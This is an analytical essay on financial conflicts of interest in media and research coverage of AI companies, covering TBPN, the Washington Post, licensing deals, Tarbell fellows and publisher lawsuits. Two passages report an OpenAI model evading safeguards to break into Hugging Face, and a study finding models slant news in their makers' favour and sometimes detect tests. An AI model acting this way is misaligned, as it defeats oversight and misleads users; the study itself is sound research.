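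In Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), Lehane defended the deal by arguing that the show will be more effective the more independent it is and the more people recognise that. This is the argument from reputation again, since OpenAI has paid for the hosts' credibility and would lose it by scripting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect them to "go any easier on us", and Coogan pointed out that a live show leaves no time to get anything approved. I see no reason to doubt that the hosts can mock Altman on air.

 

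But jokes at Altman's expense are easy to see and would serve Lehane's purpose. His argument gives OpenAI much less reason to care about subjects the hosts never raise.

An essay in Fortune (2026) defended the purchase differently, arguing that audiences don't care who pays as long as people they trust keep making something worthwhile. But a show can keep its viewers while becoming less fair. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Luo and colleagues that investors gave less weight to the Dow Jones newswire after its sale, even though its coverage hadn't measurably changed.

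The Decoder called the two promises contradictory, since OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. Other critics thought TBPN had little independence to lose. PPC Land, drawing on the sports and culture site Defector, noted that powerful guests already came to TBPN because they expected no hard questions. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* quoted Coogan as saying, "We were never in the scoop industry." Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, and the two had known each other for about 13 years.

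If these critics are right, the sale may have changed TBPN very little, and later evidence fits that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* reports that Hays saw the public's fear as an opening for companies to sell solutions. It also describes TBPN's analysis as close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. But podcasts that OpenAI doesn't own were hardly tougher. Dwarkesh Patel, a popular interviewer, focused on the technical details of the break-in and compared the AI agents' coordination to an ancient Macedonian army.

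TBPN's episodes are public, so a researcher could compare its treatment of OpenAI before and after April 2026 with that of similar podcasts over the same months. The researcher could also count how many guests come from OpenAI's rivals. When TBPN was sold, Axios doubted that executives from those companies would keep appearing, and their absence would bias the show even if the hosts' questions stayed the same.

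Companies have used media to promote themselves before, with mixed success. In the 1950s, General Electric sponsored a television drama series presented by Ronald Reagan (Michigan Public, 2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched an upbeat technology magazine called *Future* in 2021 and closed it less than 18 months later. In *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, Futrelle (2026) attributes the failure to dullness. Readers' boredom offers some protection against promotional media, but less when the owner doesn't need the outlet to make money.

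### Bezos and the Washington Post

Bezos's financial interest in AI is mainly through Amazon. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and in 2026 it put $50 billion into OpenAI and promised Anthropic up to $25 billion more, according to GeekWire. Both developers agreed to spend heavily on Amazon's cloud computing. Bezos also backs Prometheus, an AI company that works on engineering and manufacturing and raised $12 billion in June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Jeff Bezos-backed AI startup Prometheus raises $12 billion* (2026). Because the *Post*'s owner gains from the success of several competing developers, he has more reason to want friendly coverage of AI in general than to want one chatbot to beat another.

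A *Washington Post* spokesperson told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2018 that the paper discloses Bezos's ownership whenever Amazon comes up in more than a glancing way. *Did The Washington Post pull its punches on Amazon and USPS?* (2018) compared the *Post*'s coverage of a government review of postal rates with the *Wall Street Journal*'s. In its headline, the *Journal* said the changes were likely to hit Amazon, while the *Post* said the review was "not just for Amazon". The article found no evidence of deliberate favouritism, but it quoted a *Post* employee who admitted to doing "less critical thinking about Amazon" than about Facebook or Google out of gratitude for the job, a bias that no rule about interference can prevent.

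In October 2025 the paper's opinion section stopped following the custom, at least for a while. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, identified three editorials within two weeks that supported something in which Bezos or Amazon had a stake and did not say so:

- An editorial on 15 October praised the military's plans for small nuclear reactors. Amazon had bought a stake in a company that develops them.
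- Three days later, another urged Washington's local government to approve self-driving cars faster. Amazon's self-driving company, Zoox, had just named the city as its next market.
- The last defended President Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom. Amazon was helping to pay for it. The *Post* added this fact after a journalism professor asked about it, without telling readers that the text had changed.

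The *Post*'s news reporters continued to disclose such ties routinely. The difference between the news and opinion sections probably reflects how much Bezos had intervened in each. He had blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, then told the opinion section to focus on personal liberties and free markets, and brought in a new editor to run it.

The *Post* clearly lost the appearance of independence, but there is little evidence on whether Bezos's holdings affected what the editorials argued. A free-market editorial page would support reactors and self-driving cars whoever owned it, and Amazon is in so many industries that such a page will often take positions that benefit the company by coincidence. Three examples also don't show how many other editorials touched on Bezos's interests and disclosed them.

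More than 300,000 digital subscribers to the *Washington Post* cancelled after the blocked endorsement. That loss did not stop Bezos from overhauling the opinion pages, after which another 75,000 cancelled. In February 2026 the *Post* laid off many journalists, closed its sports desk and cut back international and local news (Techdirt, *Jeff Bezos Is Destroying What’s Left Of The Washington Post*, 2026). Before the layoffs, Bezos had complained to Trump over dinner that nobody at the paper listened to him, according to book excerpts reported by Caffier (*Jeff Bezos Called Washington Post His Worst Investment*, 2026). If this is true, it is some evidence that the newsroom was independent of him in the past, but not that it will remain so.

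Amazon's film business raises a similar suspicion. The Daily Beast's *Trump-Friendly Studio Abruptly Drops Movie About Tech Giant* reports that Amazon dropped a film portraying Altman as a schemer after making large deals with OpenAI. The timing suggests that the deals may have influenced the decision, but studios abandon films for many reasons.

### The Ellison family and TIME

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies data centres to OpenAI under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His son David has run Paramount, the parent company of CBS News, since his company Skydance took it over in August 2025 with the family's backing. Two months later Paramount bought an opinion and news site founded by Bari Weiss and made her editor-in-chief of CBS News, reporting directly to David Ellison. OpenAI can pay Oracle only if it keeps raising and earning money, so the family gains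 when the public and investors have confidence in OpenAI. Because that gain doesn't depend on CBS praising any particular model, an effect on coverage would be more likely to appear in stories about whether the spending on data centres makes sense than in reviews of chatbots.

Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, still owned *TIME* in April 2026, according to Michigan Public. His clearest interest is in coverage of workplace AI agents, because Salesforce sells its own to businesses. Salesforce has also invested in Anthropic, but the investment is small next to Amazon's. *TIME* publishes a yearly list of the most influential people in AI. A place on the list is a kind of favourable verdict, but unlike a test score, it has no published method that an outsider could rerun.

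### A chatbot test with a tie to the winner

In June 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, then the *Post*'s technology columnist, tested five chatbots' reading comprehension. He gave them a novel, medical research, legal agreements and speeches by Trump, and a panel of experts judged the answers. The panel included some of the texts' authors, as the federal courts' newsletter AI & the Law (2025) notes. Anthropic's Claude came first. ChatGPT did best on politics and literature but poorly on legal documents, and no chatbot scored above 70 percent, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Which AI Bot Reads Best?* Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Google's Gemini did worse.

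The *Post* had ties to the makers of both leading chatbots, through Amazon's stake in Anthropic and its own partnership with OpenAI.

A reader who knew this could work out roughly how much more suspicious to be. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that the test favoured Claude. Suppose also that Claude had a 30 percent chance of winning a fair test and a 60 percent chance of winning a slanted one. After Claude's win, the probability of a slanted test is

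(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.18.

Her suspicion should rise from 10 to about 18 percent, so a fair test is still a much more likely explanation. These numbers are invented, but her resulting suspicion stays modest unless she starts out very suspicious or thinks Claude was very unlikely to win fairly. Claude was among the strongest models available in mid-2025, so it could easily have won fairly.

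The panel of outside experts makes slanted scores less likely, because Fowler would have had to influence the experts or choose them for their tastes, but it doesn't prevent a slanted choice of task. Someone who wanted Claude to win might well have picked long documents, which it was known to handle well. Fowler tested the most popular chatbots for this kind of work. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, wasn't one of them, so it was left out, which also spared it a possible bad score.

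Fowler's other columns do little to show whether he favoured Anthropic. In one, quoted in a forum thread called *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)*, the best image editor was Gemini, which is made by Google, one of Amazon's main rivals. Claude didn't generate images, so a tester who favoured Anthropic could have praised Gemini without hurting Claude's standing. An outlet with no tie to Amazon or Anthropic could provide much better evidence by repeating the reading test on new documents.

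The *Post*'s disclosure policy, as its spokesperson described it in 2018, applied to articles that mentioned Amazon. A review of Claude that didn't mention Amazon would therefore fall outside the policy. To see any conflict of interest, a reader would have to know both that Bezos owns the paper and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

### Chatbots as their makers' own news channels

People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, including news about the companies that make them. A developer has more control over a chatbot than any press owner has over a newspaper, because it trains the model and writes its standing instructions. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models treat their own makers more leniently. The study presented 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company. Its 25 prompts asked, for example, whether a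 story was correct, how it reflected on the company, or what the user should do about it.

Other language models then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its wording, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers kinder to the company. A simple average of these grades would mislead. Some models are kind about everyone, and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the equation

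score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × own + error,

where *own* is +½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ if it is about another company. The terms for model and story absorb general kindness and the seriousness of the scandal. What remains, θ, is the extra kindness that a company's models show towards that company. It could in theory range from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean total praise for the maker and total condemnation of everyone else.

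| Company | Estimated θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect for xAI corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and the effect for OpenAI to about 0.14. To test whether chance could explain the results, Finke and Casper shuffled the data a million times and recalculated θ each time. For the top four companies, shuffled data almost never produced an effect as large as the real one. They had registered the method in advance, so they are unlikely to have searched for one that gave a striking answer.

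A user would not notice an effect the size of OpenAI's in any single conversation, because the answer would seem reasonable and just happen to stress the weaknesses of the accusation. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.7 read a complaint about a month-long wait for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, it advised the user to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper chose that example because it was unusually favourable.

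The study has some weak points. It included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google's Gemini helped to select the stories, which could bias a study that includes Google, although the adjustment for each story should remove most of any such bias. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Claude models wrote in at least 23 answers that they might be facing one. The newest model was the least partial at all four companies whose models showed an effect. This could mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising tests.

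The experiment can't show why the effect exists. A developer might intend it. xAI's head of engineering has acknowledged that Grok's instructions at one point steered it away from sources accusing Elon Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The effect could also be a by-product of training, for example on employees' writing about their company. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects but also careful about actions of its own that could harm Anthropic's reputation, and a model might apply that caution too widely. Finke and Casper also raise the possibility that a model develops the tendency by itself because protecting its maker serves its other goals. The effect is evidently avoidable, since Google's and Meta's models don't show it.

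Many testers now use language models to grade answers, and Kapoor and colleagues used them to read their logs. Finke and Casper found no sign that the judge models in their study favoured answers from their own makers' models. But they withheld the names of the models that wrote the answers, and the result may not hold if testers leave the names in.

### How editorial firewalls work

An editorial firewall is a rule or body that keeps owners and sales staff out of decisions about content. Its strength depends mostly on who can remove the editor and who can act when the owner breaks the rule.

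| Outlet | Who appoints and dismisses the editor | Who enforces the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| TBPN | OpenAI, as the hosts' employer | The parties to the sale agreement |
| *Washington Post* | Bezos and the publisher he picks | Nobody outside the company |
| *Wall Street Journal* after 2007 | News Corp, with a special committee's approval | The special committee |
| *Guardian* | The Scott Trust | The Scott Trust |

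TBPN relies on a contract to protect its editorial independence. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach or what the hosts could claim if one occurred. Viewers have no rights under it, and the hosts, who are most likely to notice interference, would have to bring a complaint against their own employer.

The family that sold the *Wall Street Journal* to News Corp secured an agreement that a committee of five outsiders had to approve the appointment or dismissal of the paper's top editors. A few months later, in April 2008, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the new owner. Because he resigned, the committee's veto over dismissals was of little use, and it learned of his departure only after he had agreed to go. The committee complained publicly, then approved Rupert Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson.

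The committee also had no say over ordinary coverage. The studies of the sale found that, while the committee was in place, the *Journal*'s front page became more political and its tone towards News Corp's competitors grew harsher. An owner who has chosen a sympathetic editor can get such changes without breaking any rule.

Trust ownership removes the outside owner. The Scott family put the *Guardian* into a trust in 1936. The trust's successor, a company that kept its name, exists to secure the paper's editorial independence and pays no dividends. The trust appoints the editor, and its board chooses its own new members. In the 1960s the chairman of the newspaper company, Laurence Scott, explored a merger with *The Times*. The editor opposed it, the trust's chairman supported the editor, and the merger didn't happen. The trust has a better record than the *Journal*'s committee, probably because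 it owned the paper and could refuse the merger.

Trust ownership also has weaknesses. In 2024 the Scott Trust agreed to sell the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper. Journalists went on strike to stop the sale, but nobody above the trust could overrule it. The model is also expensive. The *Guardian* covers its losses from an endowment of more than £1 billion, which few newspapers and no independent AI tester can match. A trust also doesn't prevent a paper from earning money from AI developers, and the *Guardian* signed a content agreement with OpenAI in 2025.

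## Licensing deals, advertising and donor-paid reporters

The Scott Trust protects the *Guardian*'s editor from an outside owner, but the paper still earns money from OpenAI. So do many other outlets that aren't owned by an AI company or investor. A customer or donor can't dismiss an editor but may still influence coverage.

### How a payment can influence coverage

An outlet has a financial reason to hold back criticism if the payer can stop paying. Roughly, the expected cost of a critical story is

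(increase in the chance of losing the payer) × (payments still to come).

Suppose a developer pays a publisher $50 million a year, and the publisher hopes to renew the contract for another five years. An investigation that makes renewal 2 percentage points less likely has an expected cost of $5 million, far more than most investigations earn. The expected cost is zero if the money is a grant that the payer has already handed over and won't repeat. Fixed payments protect the outlet from this pressure until renewal approaches. If fear of losing money matters, coverage should soften towards the end of a contract, whereas gratitude, which a *Washington Post* employee admitted to feeling about Amazon, would soften it from the start.

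Technology companies have stopped paying publishers before. Facebook chose not to renew its news licences in 2022, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Google paused licensing arrangements with Californian outlets in 2023, while the state's legislators considered a bill to make platforms pay for news. Neither company was reacting to a hostile article. *Google, the media patron* (Fanta and Dachwitz, 2020) notes that Google's contracts for News Showcase reportedly let it end payments to a publisher that joins a legal claim against it. Such a clause deters lawsuits, but its effect on reporting is less clear.

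Editors may also hold back criticism when nobody has threatened them. Fanta and Dachwitz interviewed 25 German media executives and journalists about Google, which had given European media more than €200 million since 2013. The interviewees knew of no attempt by Google to influence editorial decisions, but several journalists feared self-censorship, and one compared it to a dog's inhibition against biting. Interviews can't establish whether self-censorship happened, because people who censored themselves might not admit it or even notice.

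Money also influences which subjects get a reporter. A foundation that pays for a health reporter will get more health stories, even if it never asks for a particular one.

### What advertisers get for their money

Advertising is easier to study than licensing, because thousands of companies advertise and researchers can see what each one spends in each publication. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) used such data from 1997 to 2002 to test whether three American personal finance magazines and two newspapers were more likely to recommend a mutual fund if the company running it had bought advertising from them.

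The raw figures look damning. In an average year, *Money* magazine's list of 100 recommended funds included at least one from 84 percent of the companies that had spent over $1 million on advertising in the magazine, against 7 percent of those that had spent nothing. But large advertisers also run more funds, and good funds may advertise more. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore estimated an equation of the form

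recommendation = α + γ × (advertising in this publication) + controls + error.

The controls include the fund's fees, past returns, size and star rating, and the company's total advertising spending. The comparison is limited to funds of the same type in the same month. The coefficient γ therefore measures the link between advertising in a particular magazine and recommendations in that magazine.

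For *Money*, another $1 million of advertising by a fund company raised the chance of a recommendation for each of its funds by 0.2 percentage points, from a base of about 0.5 percent. Reuter and Zitzewitz then used the equation to predict each magazine's recommendations with and without the effect of advertising.

| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Predicted recommendations that change without the advertising effect |
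|---|---|---|
| *Money* | 15% | 8.5% |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 22% |
| *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* | 28% | 23% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | No detectable effect |
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | No detectable effect |

The magazines may have favoured advertisers because they depended on them more than the *Journal* did, but the comparison is weak because the *Journal* column studied mostly reported news about funds instead of recommending them. Advertisers also don't choose magazines at random, and may prefer those whose readers already like their funds. But a long-standing preference among readers doesn't easily explain why companies that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't.

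Funds that received a favourable mention in one of the magazines took in 7 to 8 percent more money over the next year. Readers probably lost little from the bias, because the funds that advertisers displaced would have earned about the same. *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no advertising, was no better at predicting returns. The domestic share funds it recommended did slightly worse than similar funds, at least before adjusting for risk.

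Reuter had earlier compared scores in *Wine Spectator* with those in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no advertising, and found that *Wine Spectator* rated advertisers' wines slightly higher, relative to *Wine Advocate*, than it did other wines. About half the difference was associated with selective retasting, in which *Wine Spectator* gave advertisers' wines a second chance. Blind tasting doesn't prevent this. An AI tester could do the same by rerunning a benchmark when a sponsor's model did badly. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, publishing the better of two runs adds about 1.7 points on average, even if the tester conducts each run honestly.

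*A Friendly Turn* (Focke, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi, 2015) examined almost 1.6 million ordinary business news articles about 4,009 companies in 41 American newspapers. It compared how each newspaper covered the same company after the company had advertised more or less in it, controlling for anything that affected the company's coverage in all newspapers that week. Newspapers used fewer negative words about companies that had recently advertised with them. The difference was greatest after bad news, such as disappointing earnings, and was smaller but still present at national newspapers.

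Focke and colleagues found no sign that newspapers flattered companies to win future advertising. If the same holds for AI licensing, an outlet with a contract may be more likely to slant its coverage than one that hopes for a contract. But the hope of a deal could affect coverage more in licensing than in advertising, because a newspaper has many potential advertisers and only a handful of AI companies that might license its archive.

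#### Car recalls

Car recalls are an unusually good test of whether advertising leads newspapers to omit news, because readers want to know about a dangerous model and the carmaker would prefer that they didn't. If newspapers that carry a carmaker's advertisements cover its recalls less, the difference is hard to attribute to readers' tastes. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, by the economist Graham Beattie and co-authors, examined how American newspapers covered car recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and the effect was larger for more serious defects.

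Regularity matters because a newspaper can expect to keep a steady customer, and so has something to lose by offending it. Beattie and co-authors also found that the bias was smaller where newspapers competed for readers and larger where online platforms competed with them for advertising. They present suggestive evidence that less coverage went with more fatal accidents. If that link is causal, the harm was far greater than in the mutual fund study, where readers could buy a similar fund and earn the same return.

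The recall study is probably the best guide to how payments might affect news about AI safety. A developer that discloses a security flaw is in a similar position to a carmaker announcing a recall, and an outlet can help either company by covering the news briefly or not at all.

### AI companies' money in journalism

Copyright holders and AI companies had signed about 280 content licences by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). Not all of them involve news. The largest reported news deal is OpenAI's with News Corp, worth around $250 million in cash and credits over five years, according to *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (*Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), 2024). News Corp takes in more than $8 billion a year, so the licence supplies roughly 0.6 percent of its revenue, a smaller share than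 mutual funds supplied to either newspaper in the Reuter and Zitzewitz study. The licence supplies a larger share of News Corp's profit, because licensing old articles costs the company almost nothing.

OpenAI pays for new journalism at Axios under a three-year deal announced in January 2025. It funded local newsletters in four American cities, and the companies added nine more in 2026. Axios also gets free credits for OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles. Neither company will disclose the amount or whether the deal stops Axios from suing, according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said the proposal had won over Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who later took charge of TBPN, and that OpenAI needed "some wins".

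VandeHei told CJR that the contract does not mention an editorial firewall because both sides took Axios's independence for granted. If OpenAI asked for a softer story, Axios would have no clause to cite in refusing, but the contract would not oblige it to agree. He added that readers can judge whether the coverage is biased. They would need to know about the deal to do so, and Axios does not mention it in most of its stories on OpenAI unless they concern media deals. Axios has nevertheless reported at length on teenagers' suicides allegedly linked to ChatGPT and on OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. Local reporters whose newsletters OpenAI helped to start have covered disputes over data centres.

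The newsletters aren't yet profitable, so the local reporters depend on OpenAI's money more than Axios's national staff do. Any Axios reporter who angers OpenAI puts local reporters' jobs at risk, and for a local reporter that may include their own.

OpenAI also gives money through intermediaries. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, $5 million plus $5 million in credits. It has since promised another $5 million plus $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, which ends by disclosing Axios's own deal with OpenAI. The first round led to grants for 31 newsrooms. One recipient, the New York outlet The City, used ChatGPT to map which neighbourhoods it had covered, but didn't mention the grant in its article about the project. Readers would have had to trace the money through the American Journalism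 Project to learn that OpenAI had helped pay for the newsroom's AI work.

Some critics think these payments are meant to prevent lawsuits more than bad press. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal* reports that journalism professor Jeff Jarvis called them essentially hush money and "pure lobbying". The deals haven't silenced everyone. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes Damon Beres of *The Atlantic*, who called his employer's agreement a "devil's bargain", and Bryan Walsh of Vox, who compared such deals to publishers' earlier hopes for traffic from Facebook. But a publisher may tolerate an angry column about its own contract more easily than a long investigation of the company that pays it.

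#### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured whether a licence or grant from an AI company changes an outlet's coverage of that company. The evidence for an effect is an analogy with advertising. Critical stories published by outlets that took the money are the evidence against one, but readers can't tell from these how many more would have appeared without it.

Researchers could fill this gap with existing methods. Outlets signed deals with OpenAI at different times, beginning with the Associated Press in July 2023, so a difference-in-differences study could compare their coverage of the company with that of outlets without a deal. The comparison group should exclude outlets that are suing OpenAI. If a licensed outlet's coverage became 1 point more favourable while a suing outlet's became 2 points less favourable, the difference between them would grow by 3 points, but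 the licence would account for only 1. Researchers could also apply the recall design by counting how many stories each outlet ran about the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

### The Tarbell Center dispute

Some funding for AI journalism comes from people who worry about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays the salaries of early-career reporters who spend several months or more covering AI at outlets such as *Time*, Bloomberg and the *Los Angeles Times*. Its largest donor is the foundation Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often regard advanced AI as a possible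 threat to humanity.

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the source of the reporter's salary, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

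OpenAI was right to want the disclosure. The institute had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, so an organization in the story had helped pay its reporter. A reader who knew this could reasonably ask whether it affected the story, even if every sentence was accurate.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, defended the program by telling Tani that the center never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and people at several host newsrooms said fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving also said it has no part in coverage decisions. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of responding to the findings. Tarbell's firewall is stronger than TBPN's in one respect, because the fellows' editors do not work for the organization that funds the fellowships.

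Even so, it can't stop donors from influencing what reporters cover, because donors have already made part of that choice by funding reporters who cover only AI. Interviews with 40 people at American nonprofit newsrooms and foundations, which the researchers summarised in CJR, suggest that such influence is common. Newsrooms traditionally forbid advertisers to influence editorial decisions, but foundations often fund newsrooms on the understanding that they will have some influence.

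Critics say that the fellows' stories reflect their donors' concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It also reported that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs, which shows how attractive a free reporter can be. But the review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes and data centres' energy use, so it can't show that donors changed the coverage. The *Examiner* also found some positive stories and noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which would encourage any reporter to write them.

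A fairer test would compare each fellow's stories with those of colleagues on the same newsroom's technology desk, and with what the newsroom covered before the fellow arrived. An outlet that had no AI reporter may gain accurate, critical stories about OpenAI that would never have existed without the donors. By the definition used here, that reporting would not be independent in fact, because its publication depended on the money, but the public might be better informed.

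Tani thought editors should be wary of reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. He disclosed that Semafor, his employer, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing the fellow's work. Semafor had also announced a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, in 2024. Tani asked a media ethics specialist for an opinion on the Tarbell arrangement, but the specialist declined because of a conflict of interest.

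### Publishers that test or sue their rivals

Publishers can have a financial conflict of interest that biases them against AI companies, even without donor funding. AI assistants summarise publishers' articles, often without payment, and may keep readers from visiting their websites. A test showing that assistants garble the news would help publishers win back readers and negotiate better licences.

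The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published such a test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

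The broadcasters had a stake in these results, and they chose the questions, set the standard and graded the answers. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible. That was a sensible way to test how assistants treat that work, but it made sourcing, the fault that most concerns publishers, a large part of the result. A user who asks who won an election may not care which broadcaster the answer cites. For that user, the 20 percent figure is more relevant than the 45 percent in the headlines.

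Other evidence suggests that the broadcasters didn't simply look for the worst possible result. They could have led with the finding that 81 percent of the answers had some problem, including minor faults. They also reported large differences between the assistants. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, and Perplexity, the best of the four, in 30 percent. Only months earlier, the BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity over its use of BBC content. Hostility towards one company therefore doesn't explain the ranking, though a shared dislike of all four assistants could still have made the grading stricter.

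An outside group could check this by having people with no stake grade a sample of the same answers. Hiding the assistants' names would stop graders from favouring one over another, but they could still be too hard on all of them. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025, so the error rates are out of date even if the grading was fair.

#### Outlets in court

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in 2024. Ziff Davis, which is also suing OpenAI, owned the product-review sites CNET and PCMag when it filed its case in 2025. A reviewer at either site who criticised ChatGPT would have been criticising a product of the company that the site's owner was suing.

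OpenAI argues that the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against it has affected the paper's journalism. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that the *Times* places its disclosures about the case in the middle of stories, where they repeat the paper's legal claims. It also accuses the *Times* of barely covering two court decisions in June 2025 that favoured AI companies, while the *Wall Street Journal*, NPR and others reported them fully. OpenAI is the defendant, so its account needs checking. Counting articles would be an easy way to test the second accusation.

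The complaint about placement shows that a newsroom can't satisfy every company it covers by choosing where to put a bracketed disclosure. OpenAI wanted NBC to disclose a tie because the tie cast doubt on the reporter, and it objects to the *Times*'s disclosures because they cast doubt on OpenAI. The two positions are compatible.

Lawsuits can also affect research. OpenAI says that its opponents' lawyers cited a study in court without disclosing that they had funded it, and that they withdrew the study in 2026 after a judge granted OpenAI's motion.

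### Whether opposed conflicts cancel out

Some outlets take money from OpenAI and others are suing it, but any opposing biases won't necessarily cancel out, because nothing in the licensing market or the courts makes them equal in size or readership. Suppose one outlet adds 4 points to its review of ChatGPT because of a licence, and another takes off 4 points because of a lawsuit. The average of the two scores is then right, but if the licensed outlet has three times as many readers, the average reader sees a score that is 2 points too high. Someone who reads only one of the outlets gets the full 4-point bias.

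A publisher's commercial and legal ties to AI companies can also reinforce each other. OpenAI pays News Corp, and two News Corp businesses, Dow Jones and the *New York Post*, sued Perplexity in 2024. In a comparison of ChatGPT with Perplexity, both ties would favour ChatGPT. The *Times* is suing OpenAI and Perplexity and has a licensing deal with Amazon, so its ties would favour Amazon's assistant over either.

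Opposed conflicts of interest work better against omission, since one willing outlet is enough to make bad news public. If five outlets each have an even chance of dropping a story and decide independently, all five will drop it only about 3 percent of the time. A publisher in litigation with OpenAI has a strong reason to run an embarrassing story that a licensed publisher would rather avoid, and OpenAI has a strong reason to point out any mistakes in it. This fits the finding that competition for readers reduced the bias in coverage of car recalls. Opposed conflicts help only if the rival publisher can get the story, which is much harder when the evidence is in a confidential test of an unreleased model.

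It also fails when all the outlets share an interest, as the television networks did over free airwaves in 1996. Publishers that license their articles to AI companies and publishers that sue those companies disagree about tactics, but both gain if courts and the public believe that AI companies should pay for news. A newspaper with a licensing deal would not have balanced the broadcasters' test of AI assistants, because it would also benefit from evidence that assistants misuse journalism.

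OpenAI and the donors behind Tarbell disagree about regulation, but both may have reasons to present AI as extremely powerful. OpenAI wants to attract investors, and the donors want to draw attention to the danger. A reporter who suspects that a new model is less impressive than it looks might find that neither side wants to pay for the story.

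## University labs that depend on AI companies

AI companies control much of the computing power, data and access to models that university labs need for AI research. This may make it harder for the labs to do the sceptical work that neither OpenAI nor Tarbell's donors would want to fund. Academics still have some freedom and incentive to do it, because no AI company can dismiss a tenured professor and they can make their names by showing that a famous result is wrong.

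### What labs receive, and what readers can see

Companies support academic research in at least five ways. Many papers end with a funding statement, but it reveals little beyond direct grants.

| Channel | What the lab or its members could lose | Does a funding statement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The next grant | Usually, if the money paid for that paper |
| Free computing and model credits | Renewal of the credits | Sometimes |
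| Joint appointments | A company salary | No, but the list of authors' employers may |
| Internships, fellowships and later jobs | Students' income and prospects | Rarely |
| Access to data | Material for the next paper | No, but the description of the data may |

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects that evaluate AI. They considered a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but company credits, which the provider can withdraw, to be only partly under its control. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data and funding behind them were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from how the researchers defined independence.

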